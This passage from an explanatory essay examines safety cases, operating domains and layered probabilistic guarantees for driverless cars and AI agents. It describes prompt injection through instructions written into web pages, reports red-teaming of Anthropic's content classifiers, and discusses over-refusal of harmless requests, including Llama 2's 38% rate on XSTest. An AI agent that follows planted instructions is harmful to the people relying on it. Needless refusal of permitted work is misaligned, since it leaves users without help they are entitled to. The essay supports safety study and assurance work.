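This closes a gap left by a plain guarantee of the form A ⇒ G, which requires nothing when A is false. For operation outside the context, the developer has to show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions, and has a strategy for keeping risk low while outside. The developer also has to justify the definition of the context, with evidence that it is sufficient for safe operation.

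The York guidance covers work before deployment and leaves safety management during operation to other processes. It therefore calls for good evidence that the description will match the real environment, but does not cover the records that would show whether it did.

Bloomfield and colleagues add a way to attack such an argument. They build a case from claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them, then look for defeaters, which are reasons to think that a claim is false or that the evidence doesn't support it. The developer has to answer each defeater or weaken the claim. Suppose a company claims that its driverless car never keeps driving when visibility is below 60 m, and offers test results for its fog sensor as evidence. The table applies four of their general challenges to this example.

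| Challenge | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| The fog sensor and the camera may fail in the same conditions | Measure visibility in a different way as well, for example with roadside weather stations |
| The tests used even fog, but real fog comes in patches | Test with patches and measure how quickly the car responds |
| The simulated fog may not resemble real fog | Compare sensor readings from both |
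| The sensor may mistake spray from a lorry for fog and stop the car in a fast lane | Study the effect of false alarms on surrounding traffic |

The fourth challenge is the easiest for developers to miss. Bloomfield and colleagues listed overzealous monitors as a cause of unsafe behaviour in the wider system four years before stalled cars in San Francisco held up an ambulance. A company that tested only whether its sensor detected fog would have no evidence about whether its monitor could cause such behaviour.

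They also warn against assumptions about people that sound reasonable but are false, such as that pedestrians always use crossings, and against assumptions that become false once people react to the machines. They accept the critics' main point in part, agreeing that nobody can show with certainty that a set of safety requirements is complete, except in trivial cases. A safety case can't remove this doubt, but it records which doubts people considered and how they answered them. An investigator can then tell whether an accident came from a condition that nobody imagined or one that the developer had dismissed.

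### AI agents on the open internet

The environment of an AI agent built on a large language model is harder to describe than a city street. The agent can read web pages, run programs and send messages without a person approving each step, so its environment includes whatever anyone has put on the internet. Physics limits how fast a lorry can accelerate, but nothing similar limits what a web page can contain. An attacker can write instructions into a page, hoping the agent will follow them. Designers can limit what the agent can do, for example by not letting it send money, but each limit also rules out some useful tasks.

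The most ambitious approach is to describe the environment anyway. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose adding three parts to AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the rule from Li and colleagues' survey, the world model is m, and its accuracy is part of A.

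"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 nobody has written a model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. The middle levels include models that a program learns from data and models that human experts have checked. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. A program that only has to produce correct mathematical proofs could reach this level, since a proof's correctness doesn't depend on the outside world. For a system that acts in the world, level 5 requires a guarantee over every environment, which a car could meet only by staying parked.

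Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong proofs about AI systems in the physical world are out of reach, and that the best available guarantees cover rough approximations over short periods. He objects to the assumption that the physical world can be modelled well enough, not to the mathematics. For example, engineers could plausibly prove that a DNA synthesis machine refuses every sequence on a list of known dangers. To prove that it never makes anything harmful, they would need a model of what any possible sequence could do in a human body, and no such model exists.

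Supporters of the proposal can reply that a world model only needs to cover one task, that it can give ranges where the facts are uncertain, and that a monitor can hand control to a simpler system when observations contradict the model. This reply is convincing for a task such as controlling a power station, where engineers already have good models and sensors. It is much less convincing for an agent that answers email, because the harm depends on what people will do with a message.

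A more modest approach is to define an operating domain for an AI system. Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without one, because the model has too many possible uses. Similarly, regulators approve a particular aircraft design under particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. She proposes describing an AI system's domain by its application, the people involved, the routes by which harm can enter or leave, legally protected characteristics such as age and race, and the assets at stake. Developers would then assess each application separately.

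This makes E definite again. For example, E could be the work of a model that summarises medical notes for doctors in one hospital. But Khlaaf's headings mostly show where hazards may arise. They include no numerical boundaries like those for rain or lane width, and she leaves estimating probabilities to future research.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, combine an operating domain with a chain of guarantees, in which each layer's guarantee supplies the assumption that the next layer needs. They argue that different checks need information that becomes available at different times. Before an agent acts, one layer can check its plan against the user's instructions and the rules. Once sensors have reported, another layer can check whether the agent is inside its operating domain. The last layer can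 check the agent's movements only while the agent is moving.

In their example, a care worker asks a robot to visit three residents' rooms before three o'clock and take water to anyone who needs it. The first layer would reject a plan that enters a room during rest hours. The next cancels one visit when it detects that the room is closed for a medical procedure, and lowers the robot's speed limit in a dim corridor. The last stops the robot when a resident steps into its path. The operating domain here includes floors and lighting as well as permissions and privacy, which the domain of an agent on the internet would also need to include.

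If the layers work with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the chance that all three work is at least

$$p_1+p_2+p_3-2.$$

The formula gives 97% when the figure for each layer is 99%, but at 60% for each the result is negative and so guarantees nothing. The formula holds even if the layers fail together, which matters because more than one may rely on the same language model. The paper also gives a tighter version that adds the chance of each pair of layers failing together, but it is not a valid lower bound. If all three layers fail together in 1% of cases and never otherwise, the tighter version gives 0.97 + 0.03, or 100%, although the true figure is 99%.

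Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well. Bensalem and colleagues explain that the usual statistics for independent trials don't apply, because each step of an agent's work depends on the earlier ones, and that the probabilities have to be estimated again whenever the underlying model changes. They also leave messages from other agents to future work, though such messages are a large part of the environment on the open internet.

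An agent's environment can be uncertain even when its developer built it. In 2026 at least two leading laboratories found that test environments they had believed to be isolated were not. Anthropic disclosed this about its own environments in July, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported it about OpenAI's in August. The assumption of isolation failed even though these environments were far simpler to describe than the open internet.

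### When an AI system refuses harmless requests

Bensalem and colleagues concede that their architecture certifies safety but not usefulness, so a layer could meet its guarantee by blocking every action. Similarly, a chatbot that refused every request would never give anyone dangerous instructions, and language models already show a milder form of this problem.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures how often models refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% of the 250 harmless questions outright. The test also includes 200 questions that a model should refuse, so a developer can't get a good result by making the model answer everything.

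Researchers at Anthropic met the same tradeoff with filters that block questions and answers about dangerous subjects such as chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat over about two months. None found a single method that got past it on all ten forbidden questions, but the filter also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer design.

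The 38% and 0.05% refusal rates describe different environments, so the fall from one to the other does not measure progress. The first comes from questions chosen to look dangerous, and the second from everyday use, which rarely comes close to a forbidden subject. A biologist who asks about viruses all day may be refused far more often than one time in 2,000. The figures also come from the company itself. To judge such a filter, a buyer needs the refusal rate for their own kind of work and the rate at which attacks succeed.

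### Records that would settle the disagreement

Much of the dispute is about quantities that operators could log. Let u be the share of trips or tasks in which a system leaves its stated domain. Then

$$\text{overall failure rate}=(1-u)\,f_{\text{in}}+u\,f_{\text{out}},$$

where $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ are the failure rates inside and outside the domain. Suppose a car fails on one trip in a million inside its domain and one in 1,000 outside it, and that it leaves the domain on 1% of trips. About ten of every eleven failures then happen outside the domain. Makers who publish a guarantee for the inside, however strong, have described only a small part of the risk unless they also publish u.

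The monitor's own log can't provide u, because it omits the departures that the monitor missed. Independent reviewers would have to examine randomly chosen trips. If they checked 3,000 trips and found no missed departures, they could be 95% confident that the monitor misses departures on fewer than one trip in 1,000. The log should also record how long each detection took and what the system did next, since a car that detects a departure after ten seconds may have detected it too late.

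Reviewers could also partly test whether open settings can be described at all. They would sort departures by cause and count the causes that have occurred exactly once. By an estimate from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next departure has a completely new cause is roughly that count divided by the total number of departures. If a fleet has logged 10,000 departures and 400 causes have appeared only once, the chance is about one in 25. If the figure falls to one in 1,000 as the fleet grows, the defenders are right that a description can become good enough for that city. If it stays near one in 25, the critics are right that no list of conditions will be complete enough.

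The result depends on how finely the reviewers divide the causes, so they should set the categories in advance. The estimate also assumes that causes keep arising at about the same rates. That is plausible for weather and roadworks over a few years, but not for attacks on an AI agent, because attackers who learn which tricks the designers have logged will look for others.
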